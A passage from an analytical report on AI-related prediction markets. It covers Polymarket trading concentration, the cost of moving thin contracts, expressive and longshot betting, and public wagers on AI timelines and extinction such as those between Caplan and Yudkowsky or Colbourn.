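These percentages are a poor guide to AI contracts. Sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections dominate Polymarket's volume, so a firm that quotes prices on thousands of football games can rank among the top makers without trading an AGI contract. One percent of Polymarket's makers is about 12,400 addresses, whereas 1 percent of the wallets in the 2026 AGI contract is five. AI contracts probably do have the same split between a few wallets that keep orders in the book and a larger number that accept them. In the June log, the two regular sellers traded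 with eight other wallets over 11 matches.

Qin and Yang also sort markets by subject. Science and technology accounts for 3,969 of about a million ordinary two-outcome markets, or 0.4 percent. The effective spread is an estimate, based on trade prices, of what a taker loses to the gap between buying and selling prices. The median is 1.24 cents in science and technology, compared with 1.52 cents in politics and 0.69 cents in cryptocurrency. By this measure, science and technology markets seem reasonably liquid.

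The category combines AI with weather, space and medicine. Contracts on the next day's temperature may well make up most of it, since a platform can list new ones every day. Qin and Yang don't report concentration by category. The AGI contract had a bid-ask gap of 1 cent in May, close to normal for the site, so the gap alone doesn't show how little money is behind the quotes.

Qin and Yang found that among 1,019 settled markets, those with wider spreads had smaller forecast errors. They infer that trading costs keep casual traders out of niche markets and leave informed specialists to set the price. That would be encouraging for obscure AI contracts, but their evidence for specialists is the smaller errors, and they did not identify any specialists directly. The AGI contract also has a narrow spread, which would do little to deter casual traders if Qin and Yang are right. The wallets that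 spent a few cents each on YES in the 2025 contract seem unlikely to belong to specialists.

A large trade does not reliably indicate a well-informed trader. Qin and Yang defined a large trade as one of at least $100 and above the market's 90th percentile. The first such trade in a market was in the right direction 52.3 percent of the time, compared with 50.2 percent for all trades. Only one entry in the June log for the AGI contract reached $100.

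### How to measure concentration in one contract

Anyone can measure the number of traders and the concentration of trading in a particular Polymarket contract instead of relying on the platform's averages. The first steps are to list every match in the contract's YES and NO shares and remove the platform's own addresses. Two of these addresses appear as takers wherever Polymarket routed an order, so leaving them in could make Polymarket look like the contract's biggest trader. Removing them reduces the volume in Qin and Yang's archive from $60.9 billion to $28.6 billion. The volume figures that trackers publish may include some of this double counting.

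Next, the analyst puts all trades on one scale by treating a purchase of NO as a sale of YES, and adds up each wallet's trades. The top-10 share is the part of the total that belongs to the ten busiest wallets. The Gini coefficient uses all the wallets. It is 0 if each trades the same amount, and it approaches 1 if a single wallet among many does all the trading. With n wallets ranked from smallest to largest, and xᵢ as the amount that the wallet in place i traded,

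G = 2 × (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n × total) − (n + 1)/n.

In the June log, ten wallets traded between 2.6 and 182 shares each, counting each match once for each side. Because only ten wallets traded, the top-10 share is 100 percent. The two regular sellers account for half of the total, and the Gini coefficient is 0.49.

That is far below the 0.94 that Qin and Yang find for takers on the whole platform, but the comparison is misleading because tiny trades by additional wallets raise the Gini coefficient. If 90 more wallets had each bought a penny's worth of YES, the coefficient here would also have risen to about 0.94, even though the same traders would still have accounted for nearly all the volume. A high coefficient can reflect either a few dominant traders or many people trying out the site. Tiny trades barely affect the top-10 share, so it is the better measure for a small contract.

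Neither number shows which side the big wallets are on. To find out, the analyst needs each wallet's net position, which is its YES shares minus its NO shares. The two sides always hold the same total number of shares, but the number of wallets holding them can differ. If 300 wallets hold the YES shares and four hold the NO shares, many small believers may be facing a few large sellers. The reverse pattern would suggest that a few committed believers are supporting the price.

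An analyst can't work out these positions from trades alone. Qin and Yang's archive covers only filled orders, so the splits and merges of pairs would have to be collected separately. In the June log, five of the 11 matches paired someone selling YES with someone selling NO. By the end of the six days, the wallets together held 186 fewer YES shares and 186 fewer NO shares, so people were leaving the contract faster than they were joining it.

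Qin and Yang don't make these calculations for an AGI contract, and neither do Jia and Sun, who ranked Polymarket wallets by profit. PYMNTS mentions no such breakdown in Bloomberg's analysis. The two contracts that expired in 2025 would be the easiest to study because the archive covers all their trading, while the 2026 contract continued trading after the archive's last date.

### What distorts the count

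Even a careful count is unreliable because some trading habits raise it and others lower it. A person who splits a large position among five wallets is counted as five mid-sized traders, which inflates the number of participants and lowers the top-10 share. An analyst can look for wallets that received money from the same source or always trade together, but wallets with a shared funding source may just belong to different people who used the same exchange.

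Wash trading inflates the top-10 share. Someone who trades with themselves, usually through a second wallet, adds volume without taking on any risk, which makes the wallets involved look more important than they are. Qin and Yang look for wash trading by tracing trades that lead from one address through others and back to the first within a month. The median share of such trading is zero in every category, including science and technology.

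A median of zero doesn't rule out heavy wash trading in a minority of markets, and Qin and Yang warn that nobody has checked their method against confirmed cases. Fees discourage wash trading because the trader pays them on every round trip. According to Struct, neither of the contracts that expired in 2025 had collected any fees, so wash trading in them would have cost very little. The 2026 contract had collected $71 by June.

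Trading for rewards is harder to separate from ordinary trading. When a platform pays people to keep orders in the book, some will post orders for the payment rather than because they like the price. Others may make small trades in many markets, hoping the platform will later reward active users, which could explain purchases worth a cent. Polymarket introduced rebates for makers in February 2026, and maker concentration rose at about the same time. Qin and Yang think the rebates attracted professional market makers. If so, the owner of a wallet that dominates the maker side of an AGI contract may have no view on AGI, so the analyst should report makers and takers separately.

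### What it costs to move the price by 10 points

Struct's figure of $9,139 for the 2026 contract is the total of the orders waiting on both sides of the book. In June the lowest offer for YES was around 13 cents. To raise that to 23 cents, a trader would have to buy every YES share on offer between 13 and 22 cents.

The purchase cannot cost more than $9,139, but the exact cost can't be worked out from the total, which doesn't show how many shares are offered at each price. The maximum holds whether the tracker values an offer of YES at the 13 cents the buyer pays or treats it as a bid for NO and values it at the 87 cents the seller puts up.

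The actual cost is probably far lower. If half of the money is on the selling side, with equal numbers of YES shares offered at each price from 13 to 99 cents, there would be about 94 shares at each price. Buying all 938 shares at the ten lowest prices would cost $164. If all the offers were between 13 and 22 cents, buying them would cost about $4,570. If most of the offers were at high prices, moving the price would cost less than in either case. Orrery attaches a warning to the contract that small orders can move the price, and by these estimates a hobbyist could afford to move it.

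If Polymarket shows the midpoint and the best bid stays at 12 cents, buying all the offers up to 22 cents raises the displayed price only from 12.5 to 17.5 cents. To raise it to about 22 cents, the trader also has to bid 22 cents for more YES shares, and someone may sell to her at that price. If the price then falls back and she sells her 938 shares at 12 cents, she gets back about $113 of the $164 she paid. She loses about $50, plus any loss on the extra shares.

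Pushing the price down takes more money. A trader who owns no YES shares has to buy NO, which costs 88 cents when the best bid for YES is 12. With the same 94 shares at each price, lowering the bid from 12 to 2 cents would take about $870, more than five times as much as the upward push. She would collect about $938 if no announcement came, but she needs the $870 up front. At low prices, a dollar spent on YES therefore moves the price further than a dollar spent on NO.

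A snapshot of the order book understates how much money it takes to keep the price at a new level. Between 18 May and 3 June, about $9,500 of the contract traded, slightly more than the entire visible book, but the price fell only from 14 to 12 cents. New orders replaced the old ones, and buyers and sellers largely offset each other.

Qin and Yang estimate that about 45 percent of the price movement after a trade typically lasts, based on 6,223 Polymarket markets. The median lasting effect of a burst of orders was only 0.15 cents. But the average was about 45 times larger because of the thinnest markets, where their model fits badly, so the median is a poor guide to an AGI contract.

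Whether anyone reverses the push depends on how long the contract has left. With half a year to go, a sceptic who buys NO at 77 cents earns about 30 percent if no announcement comes, which is enough to make the wait worthwhile for almost anyone who thinks an announcement is unlikely. With five years to go and a true probability of 5 percent, a price of 23 cents is still well inside the no-trade band of a fund that requires 10 percent a year. A trader could therefore spend a few hundred dollars lifting such a contract from 13 to 23 cents without giving that fund a reason to push it back.

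## What do hobbyists and expressive bettors want from a trade?

Few Polymarket users make trades close to the few hundred dollars it would take to move an AGI contract. Pew Research Center followed 11,989 accounts from 7 May to 19 June for *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (July 2026). The average trade was worth $6.50, and the median account made 46 trades on 10 different days. The typical user spent a little over $600 in those six weeks and lost less than $2. Fifty-eight percent of users gained or lost less than $100.

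About a quarter of the accounts made fewer than ten trades, while 11 percent made 1,000 or more. The busiest group traded on 39 of the 42 days on average, about $6 at a time, and the typical member lost around $140. A third of the group lost more than $1,000, and 27 percent made a similar profit. Those with small losses may trade because they enjoy it, or may expect to do better later.

Trading habits vary by subject. People who traded mostly politics made 13 trades on seven days, at about $6 each. Sports traders made 69 trades at about $9 each, and cryptocurrency traders made 59 at less than $4 each. Pew gives no figures for AI. Politics is probably the closest of the three to AI, because its contracts also depend on announcements and can take months to settle. If AI traders behave like politics traders, they make about two small trades a week.

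Pew's sampling rule makes the typical user look busier than most people who have tried the site. In early May, Pew collected the latest 4,000 trades in each of ten high-volume events and studied the 16,836 accounts behind them. An account that traded an event 400 times was far more likely to appear than one that traded it once. People who trade only obscure contracts, such as the one on an OpenAI announcement, could not appear. The study also leaves out Kalshi and Polymarket's newer American platform.

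Another 4,847 accounts, 29 percent of the sample, are missing from the results, presumably because they did nothing during the six weeks. Someone who bought YES in a long contract in April and then waited would be among them. The study describes people who keep trading, but a multi-year AI market also needs people who buy and hold.

### Why losing money doesn't reveal a motive

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, using 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. The top 1 percent of profitable users captured 76.5 percent of all profits. In the paper, 68.8 percent of users have lost money since 2022, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*. An earlier version, summarised in Edelstein's *Study* (2026), covered 1.4 million users up to October 2025,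 of whom 70.8 percent had lost money.

The exact share of users who have lost money is uncertain. *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), an interview with three of the researchers in Investments & Wealth Review, reports that about 40 percent of users are in profit. If 68.8 percent have lost money, at most 31.2 percent can be in profit, so the two figures may cover different sets of users. Pew's results imply that 56 percent of the accounts it studied lost money, but they cover only six weeks and more active traders.

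Regular losses don't show that traders want something other than money, because most traders can lose even if all of them are trying to win and every price is fair. Suppose many people buy one 5-cent share in each of ten unrelated contracts, and each share has a 5 percent chance of paying $1. The probability that all ten fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. So about six in ten of these people lose their whole 50 cents, while the rest at least double their money.

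Many small traders buy at such prices. According to BeInCrypto, Akey and colleagues found that the bottom 95 percent of users make 56 percent of their trades below 10 cents or above 90, compared with 28 percent for the top 0.1 percent of earners. Purchases above 90 cents have the opposite effect, because they produce many small winners and a few large losers. The researchers urge caution about treating the difference between the two groups as a sign of skill.

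People also lose by trading carelessly. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders post limit orders while unsuccessful ones accept the prices on offer. In the earlier version of the paper, according to Edelstein, the median user had never posted a limit order. A trader who only posted limit orders was nearly 36 percentage points less likely to lose than one who only accepted existing offers. A buyer who pays the asking price because he is in a hurry is easily mistaken for an expressive bettor.

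Others lose because they overrate themselves. Charles Martineau, who co-wrote the paper, said in a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore that the findings surprised his students, who had been obsessed with prediction markets for a year. If they were surprised that most traders lose, they presumably expected to win.

A trader who made a profit may still have had an expressive motive. For example, someone who bought NO on a 2025 AGI announcement purely out of contempt for OpenAI's marketing made money.

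### What play-money and forecasting sites reward

Manifold and Metaculus can't offer most of their users a profit, so they reward them with points and standing. Manifold gives each new user a balance of mana, its play currency, and publicly displays profits and rankings. Asterisk points out that it also lets users write their own questions, which real-money platforms do not. This helps explain why people can bet there on when AGI will arrive and not just on what a company will say about it. The author of a question usually decides how it settles, so a user who bets on AGI by 2036 also relies on the author or a moderator still being around to settle it.

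Mana has a carrying cost too, and for a skilled user it can be much higher than a fund's. Suppose she can double her balance every year by trading questions that settle quickly. Her required return is then 100 percent a year, and her no-trade band on a three-year question is

1 − (1 + 1)^−3 = 0.875,

or 87.5 cents wide. If the event has a 5 percent probability, she won't buy YES above 0.6 cents, and she won't buy NO until YES passes 88 cents. The users who are best at making mana therefore have the most reason to leave long AI questions alone. Manifold has at times reduced this cost by lending users part of the mana in their open positions. A user can also rise in the rankings before a question settles if the price moves her way, so a long question can still attract people who expect a quick change of opinion.

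Rankings also encourage risk. If only the top places bring prestige, a forecaster of average skill has a better chance of reaching them by making a few extreme bets than by making many sensible ones. An extreme price on a play-money AGI question could partly reflect bets made for this reason.

Metaculus scores its users' forecasts with a system that builds on a logarithmic rule. In the simplest version, a forecaster who gives an event probability p scores ln p if it happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. If she really believes the probability is q, her expected score is

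q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p),

which is highest when p equals q, so honesty is her best policy. If she believes 10 percent but enters 50 percent to make a point, her expected score falls from −0.33 to −0.69.

A forecaster under a scoring rule risks only her score. She has no capital tied up in the question, so she faces no carrying cost or no-trade band and can forecast 2040 as easily as next month. But she isn't penalized for a showy forecast about 2040 until that year. Scoring rules therefore discourage expressive forecasts well on short questions but only weakly on long ones, where a forecaster may also enter a number once and never revisit it.

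Some traders on these sites are AI programs, not hobbyists. The Asterisk article is by the head of a company that put AI forecasters on a play-money market in January 2024, and he says they outperformed most of the human traders. A high leaderboard rank may be very valuable to the company that runs a program, though it means nothing to the program itself.

### How to tell loyalty from belief

To test whether a bettor accepts a worse price for the side she favours, we need the prices of YES and NO and her own estimate of the probability. For example, on Kalshi's before-2030 OpenAI contract, with YES at 48 cents and NO at 57, a trader might put the chance of an announcement at 30 percent. Ignoring carrying cost, a YES share is then worth 30 cents to her on average, and a NO share is worth 70. If she buys YES anyway, she expects to lose 18 cents a share and to end up 31 cents a share worse off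 than if she had bought NO.

If her own estimate were 60 percent, the same purchase wouldn't show that she was betting expressively, because a profit-seeker would make it too. A trading record contains the prices but not the trader's estimate, so it isn't enough to identify expressive bettors. Even a trader's public forecast of when AGI will arrive may not be enough, because the contract pays on an announcement rather than on AGI's arrival.

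Hopes also influence what people believe. White (2012), in *Voters overrate favorite candidates*, describes a study co-written by Charles Manski, which found that in every election it covered, people gave their preferred candidate a better chance than others did, whatever their state or party. A voter who overrates her candidate pays too much for his shares by mistake, rather than knowingly paying extra for the pleasure of supporting him, but her orders affect the price in the same way.

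Morewedge, Tang and Larrick (2016) adjusted bets to each person's beliefs in *Betting Your Favorite to Win*, to separate those beliefs from other reasons for betting. The New York Times' *Why You Should Bet Against Your Candidate* describes one experiment, with more than 100 business students in Chicago a week before the 2000 presidential election. A student who gave Al Gore a 75 percent chance could choose between $10 if Gore won and $30 if George W. Bush won. Both options were worth $7.50 on average by her own estimate, so expected winnings could not explain a preference for either one.

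Caution could also explain the choice in that example. A 75 percent chance of $10 is safer than a 25 percent chance of $30, so a cautious Gore supporter might pick Gore without feeling any loyalty. The results of another test are harder to explain without loyalty. In two of the studies, the researchers offered college sports fans a free bet that paid a real $5 if their team lost, and more than 45 percent turned it down. They could not have lost money by accepting, and a fan who thought her team had a 40 percent chance of losing gave up $2 on average by refusing.

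The experiments covered presidential candidates and teams in several sports. According to The Journalist's Resource's *Most people won't bet against favorite candidates, teams*, a majority preferred to bet on their own side. Superstition and fear of reprisals didn't explain this preference. Reluctance to profit from other people's misery didn't either, since fans were happy to bet on outcomes that would upset the opposing team's supporters. Morewedge and colleagues conclude that betting against their own side would give people an unwelcome signal about how loyal they really are.

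If that is right, expressive betting doesn't need an audience, and even someone with an anonymous Polymarket wallet can do it. But participants accepted the disloyal bet more readily when it paid more, so expressive bettors should buy less of their side as its price rises.

*Does it pay to bet on your favourite to win* (Kossuth, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment at real betting odds. Before six of England's matches at the 2018 football World Cup, the researchers gave England supporters at the University of Warwick £3 each. Participants in one group could keep the money or bet it on England, the opponent or a draw. Payouts were based on the bookmaker Bet365's odds, so £3 on Tunisia to beat England could win £27.

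In 192 such choices, participants bet on England 52.6 percent of the time, bet on the opponent 17.2 percent of the time, and kept the money 24 percent of the time. Kossuth and colleagues found little evidence that the odds affected the choice between backing England and keeping the £3, as one would expect if people cared more about the side than the price. But the researchers didn't adjust the bets to each person's beliefs. Participants who said they chose the option with the best chance of winning were more likely to have backed England, as were those who said they wouldn't enjoy money from the other team's victory. A stated wish to be loyal had no statistically clear effect.

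After an England defeat, people who had bet on the team reported a drop of roughly half a point or more on a seven-point happiness scale, compared with those who had kept the money. After a win, they were no happier than those who had kept it.

This is evidence about demand rather than market prices, because the participants' choices could not move Bet365's odds. There were also only 94 participants, and they were betting money that the researchers had given them. *An Investigation of Highly Identified Fans Who Bet Against their Favorite Teams* (Agha and Tyler, 2016) describes some devoted fans who instead bet on their team to lose, so that the winnings will offset the disappointment.

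It is also less clear what loyalty would mean in an AGI contract. An England fan wants England to win, but someone who has warned about AGI for years may dread the event that would prove him right. If he is loyal to his forecast, buying NO would feel like a betrayal. If he cares more about the outcome he hopes for, buying YES would be the emotional hedge, but he might refuse it because he would be profiting from a disaster. None of these experiments tests a case where a person's forecast and hopes conflict.

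### People who keep buying longshots

A taste for long odds is easier to look for than loyalty in trading data. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million wallets for longshot bias, the tendency of unlikely outcomes to trade above their true probability. It counts any purchase below 10 cents as a longshot, whether YES or NO, and calculates what the purchase would have earned if held to settlement.

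Longshot buyers lost an average of 19.35 cents per dollar spent, though the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 47 cents to a gain of 8. The loss was 6.3 percent when each contract counted equally. When the researchers first grouped related contracts by event, such as the contracts on all the candidates in one election, longshots gained 4.1 percent. The bias therefore comes mostly from events that attract heavy longshot spending or contain many separate contracts. In the technology category, which presumably includes AI, longshots lost 20.7 percent with each contract counted equally and 18.9 percent per dollar spent. Only the first of these two losses is statistically distinguishable from zero.

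If people who love long odds cause the bias, the same wallets should keep buying longshots and should bear most of the losses. At the start of each month, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe calculated the share of each wallet's spending over the previous six months that went to longshots. They then predicted that share from the wallet's volume, number of markets, months of activity and mix of subjects. The 10 percent of wallets that exceeded their predicted share by the most formed the longshot group. Because the method used only past purchases, the results of a wallet's later bets couldn't affect whether it was put in the group.

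The habit persists. The group made 26.6 percent of the next month's longshot purchases by value. Six months later, when the two purchase periods no longer overlapped, 30.4 percent of the wallets that the researchers could classify again were still in the top tenth, three times the share expected by chance.

But these wallets lost money on longshots at about the same rate as other buyers, 21.96 percent in the following month compared with 20.33 percent. Their share of gross losses, 22.6 percent, was smaller than their share of spending. If they had all stayed away, the remaining longshot buyers would still have lost about a fifth of their money, so habitual longshot buyers do not explain the bias. Inexperience doesn't explain it either, because wallets at every level of experience lost on longshots, and the most experienced fifth lost 21.6 percent.

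Many longshot buyers never intend to hold their shares until the outcome. Buyers who later sold some of the same shares made 63.6 percent of all longshot purchases by value. The 68,145 wallets that were ever in the longshot group made a combined profit of about $118 million on all their trading in settled markets. Some traders evidently buy a share at 4 cents hoping to sell it at 7, which they can do without liking long odds or having an opinion on whether the event will happen.

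The median wallet in the longshot group bought shares an average of 110 days before settlement, compared with 19 days for the others. Habitual longshot buyers therefore seem more willing than most traders to buy contracts that are slow to settle. But 110 days is less than a tenth of the wait for Kalshi's before-2030 OpenAI contract, and many of these buyers may sell long before settlement.

The findings on losses apply less well to long AI contracts. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe could calculate returns only for contracts that had settled by 29 March 2026, which excludes every long AI contract still trading. The 2026 OpenAI contract also cost 12 to 14 cents in May and June, just above their limit for a longshot. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe could not measure whether people value a position for its own sake, so their results neither confirm nor rule out expressive betting.

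### Which motives last for years

Carrying cost keeps professional traders out of long contracts, but it hardly matters to someone with $6.50 at stake. At 4 percent a year, that sum would earn 96 cents in three and a half years, too little to make most people sell. A small trader's decision to hold depends mainly on whether the reason for buying lasts.

Among the motives for trading, excitement fades fastest. Someone who buys YES on the evening of an impressive model launch wants to watch the price move, but after a few quiet days there is little to watch. Practice doesn't last much longer as a motive, because a hobbyist who wants to become a better forecaster needs results to learn from, and a contract that settles at the end of 2029 won't provide any for years. A user chasing a monthly ranking also needs quick results, even when trading with play money such as mana.

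Declaring support takes only a moment, so expressive bettors may also leave quickly. The World Cup experiment provides some evidence for this. Bets on England rose from 40 percent of choices in the group stage to 59 percent in the knockout rounds. This was partly because bets on a draw disappeared, but the researchers still found more support for England then after controlling for the odds. Expressive demand for AGI contracts may likewise surge around product launches and famous people's predictions, then die down.

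Selling shares amounts to betting on the other side, and Morewedge and colleagues found that people will pay to avoid betting against their own side. A person who bought on impulse may therefore keep the shares because selling would feel like switching allegiance. This is only an inference, since nobody in these experiments had to hold a bet for years or decide whether to sell it.

The most obvious reason to hold a contract until 2030 is a settled opinion, especially for someone who has defended it in public and wants a winning position to show for it. Some people also keep a cheap share for years as a lottery ticket. If they paid 3 cents for it, they gain little by selling at 2, and it could still pay a dollar until the deadline. Others forget that they own the shares.

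People who hold shares for years affect the price when they buy, and then stop placing orders. Hobbyists who trade when there is news probably make more of the weekly trades, even if long-term holders own more of the shares.

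## Do committed believers and sceptics bet on AI, and on which side?

People with settled public views on AI do bet on them, but the bets on record are mostly private agreements with a named opponent. In August 2026, William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, joined Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen in staking $60,000 on explosive AI-driven growth. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American output per person rises within a year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. A rebound from a recession doesn't count, because the rise is measured from the peak.

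The combined stakes of $300,000 are nearly five times the open interest in Kalshi's before-2030 OpenAI contract in June. The bettors can afford such sums for seven years partly because the agreement relies on their reputations instead of escrow. They face no cost from tying up money, only the risk that the loser won't pay.

At these odds, MacAskill's side profits on average if the probability of such growth is above 20 percent, so none of the three needs to think it more likely than not. They may want better odds than their own estimates imply, because they would collect when Americans had just become much richer and an extra dollar mattered less. MacAskill partly avoids this problem because Moll would pay his winnings to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

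Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted much worse odds in a bet dated 30 December 2024. He risked $20,000 against $2,000 from Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of generative AI. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Seven are tasks such as following the plot of a new film or writing a legal brief without inventing cases. The other three are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, so Brundage needs AI to do at least one of those.

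Brundage needs a 91 percent chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17 percent. Marcus's side of the bet reveals much less about his views, because anyone who gave Brundage less than a 91 percent chance should have taken it. Both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so they are betting on who chooses the charity. Brundage therefore loses little by displaying his confidence at poor odds.

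Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has a longer bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it, and otherwise pays $1,000. He breaks even if his chance of winning is 17 percent. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that he will judge the result. If either man dies before the bet is settled, neither side pays, so Karnofsky can profit from a catastrophe only if they both survive it.

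### Sceptics' challenges

Sceptics have offered far larger bets than they have managed to make. In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Elon Musk to a $500,000 bet over his predictions about AI (*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, 2022). Musk later predicted that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025. Marcus publicly disputed this, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the bet to $10 million (Marcus, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*). There is no sign that Musk accepted either challenge. Sceptics risk little by offering a bet that the other side is likely to ignore, so these sums are weak evidence of how much they would stake.

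In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet people who expected AGI soon, at even odds, that no more than one of several milestones would occur by 1 January 2026. The milestones included a score above 80 percent on every task in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and a training run that used either an enormous amount of computing power or a billion dollars' worth of hardware. They also proposed splitting a long bet into a series of two-year contracts, because incentives can be weak over long periods.

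By February 2025, Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave them an 8 percent chance. A commenter on Manifold, apparently one of the pair, conceded that his timelines had been too long and that he expected to lose unless progress slowed sharply. Barnett has also bet Caplan that an AI will pass Caplan's exams by 2029, so whether someone bets for or against AI can depend on the odds.

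None of these agreements shows what the bettors hold on Kalshi or Polymarket. Comments on Manifold sometimes reveal traders' positions, but they can mislead about motives. One Manifold market was on whether the median probability of an extremely bad outcome in a survey of AI researchers would exceed 5 percent. One account repeatedly announced that it was buying NO, including an order for 24 mana. It argued that the median in the latest survey was exactly 5 percent, which would not satisfy the rule. A robot symbol beside the orders suggests that a program placed them. The account's owner could fear AI and still have made that trade. There seems to be no collection of positions declared in comments on Kalshi or Polymarket.

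### Why an extinction contract doesn't pay believers

Suppose an exchange lists a contract on whether AI will cause human extinction within three years, with YES at 10 cents. Someone who puts the probability at 60 percent has no financial reason to buy YES at any price, even though 10 cents would normally be a bargain at those odds. The share is worthless if humanity survives, and if it doesn't, nobody is left to pay her or to spend the money.

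She may not want NO either. A NO share costs 90 cents and pays a dollar if humanity survives. If she put the 90 cents in a savings account at 4 percent a year instead, she would have about 101 cents after three years. She can use either sum only if she survives, so her estimate of the risk doesn't affect which is better. A sceptic who thinks extinction is impossible should also prefer the savings account.

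At this interest rate, NO becomes the better investment only when YES costs more than about 11 cents, which is the width of the three-year no-trade band. People who save their money and trade only for profit could therefore hold any estimate of the risk when the price is 5 or 10 cents. Fear of extinction can affect whether someone saves at all, because she might rather spend 90 cents now than wait three years for a dollar she may never receive.

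### Paying the believer in advance

Caplan's bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, avoids this problem by paying Yudkowsky first. Caplan sent him $100 at the start of 2017 and then announced the bet (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date.

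Leaving interest aside, a person who puts the probability of extinction at q gains, on average,

100 − (1 − q) × 200 dollars.

The believer gains on average if q is above 50 percent. At 60 percent, the average gain is $20, and the believer has $100 to spend while money is still useful. Caplan expects to double his money, so both sides can expect to profit, which was impossible with the YES share.

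A loan would serve the same purpose, because a borrower wouldn't have to repay it if the world ended. At a real interest rate of 4 percent, a $100 loan would grow to about $167 over 13 years, compared with the $200 Yudkowsky owes. Anyone who can borrow at a real rate below 5.5 percent would do better with the loan, however likely they think extinction is. Caplan makes the same calculation from the lender's side in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* and describes the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent.

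Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, has made two such bets, for shorter periods and at higher interest rates. In 2024, Vasco Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn or his heirs must pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if any of them are alive at the end of 2027. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, at the start of 2030. The real interest rate is about 21 percent a year in the first bet and at least 19 percent in the second.

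In the discussion under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, several people told Colbourn to borrow the money instead. He replied that banks had refused him a mortgage because his income was irregular, and that the interest rate on loans backed by his cryptocurrency was about 10 percent and might rise above 15. Even at a steady 15 percent, he would owe about €16,700 after three years and eight months, well below €20,000 plus inflation, but he would risk losing the cryptocurrency he had pledged.

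Colbourn said he bet mainly to show that he was serious. He also thought that giving money to PauseAI in 2024 would reduce the chance of catastrophe far more than giving twice as much in 2028. A critic in the discussion objected that bets placed for publicity make bets in general a worse guide to what people believe. Colbourn disputed that he was taking a loss, because he saw about a 50 percent chance that he would never have to repay and expected his investments to more than double if he did have to.

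The table compares the agreed bets. Believers profit on average if their chance of winning is above the break-even probability, ignoring interest and the risk of default.

| Bet | Believers' stake | Sceptics' stake | Break-even probability | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Caplan: AI ends the world | $200 | $100, paid in advance | 50% | 1 January 2030 |
| Colbourn and Grilo: extinction | €20,000 | €10,000, paid in advance | 50% | End of 2027 |
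| Colbourn and Caplan: AI ends the world | $500 | $250, paid in advance | 50% | 1 January 2030 |
| Brundage and Marcus: eight of ten tasks | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% | End of 2027 |
| Karnofsky and Caplan: world output quadruples or halves | $1,000 | $5,000 | 17% | End of 2044 |
| MacAskill's side and Moll's side: 15 percent growth | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% | End of 2033 |

All six were still open in the autumn of 2026.

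### The believer's credit

A bet paid in advance works only if the sceptic trusts the believer to repay. If Yudkowsky had had to put the $200 in escrow when he received the $100, he would have been $100 poorer from the first day, whatever he thought of the risk. Kalshi and Polymarket can't offer this kind of bet because they require full collateral.

A house would be better security than cash, because the owner can keep using it until the debt is due. Colbourn said he could sell his rental property to pay off a bet, but had heard that a contract using it as collateral probably wouldn't be enforceable. Grilo relied on trust, and expected to receive 90 percent of the promised sum. He calculated that the deal was worthwhile if he could expect at least 60 percent, given what his investments would otherwise earn.

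One commenter pointed out that someone nearly certain of doom has little reason to worry about a ruined reputation in 2028. By that logic, the most convinced believers are the riskiest people to lend to. Colbourn replied that he put the risk of doom at about 60 percent and valued his reputation more than the sums at stake. Grilo was also reassured that the money went to a campaign rather than to Colbourn himself.

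People willing to bet against near-term extinction were easier to find than people willing to bet on it. At least four people in the discussion offered to bet against Colbourn, for amounts from $100 to six figures, and one of them described himself as concerned about AI. Caplan's standing offer had no takers between Yudkowsky in 2017 and Colbourn in 2026. The terms explain some of the difference. Someone who sees a 15 percent chance of extinction by 2030 may devote a career to preventing it, but would lose $70 on average by taking $100 now and owing $200 if humanity survives.

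Caplan argues that people who took their pessimism about AI seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met a pessimist who claimed to do this. That is fair evidence that pessimists aren't nearly certain of imminent doom, but they could still sincerely believe the risk is 15 percent.

### Who is left in an extinction market

The people with a financial reason to hold an extinction contract to the end are NO buyers who will accept a low return, or who find YES priced so high that NO should return more than other investments. YES buyers need another motive. Some may want to raise the displayed probability as a warning, or to declare what they believe. Others may hope to resell during a scare, since they could collect that profit without having to survive an extinction. A market maker may end up with YES shares because other traders sold them to her.

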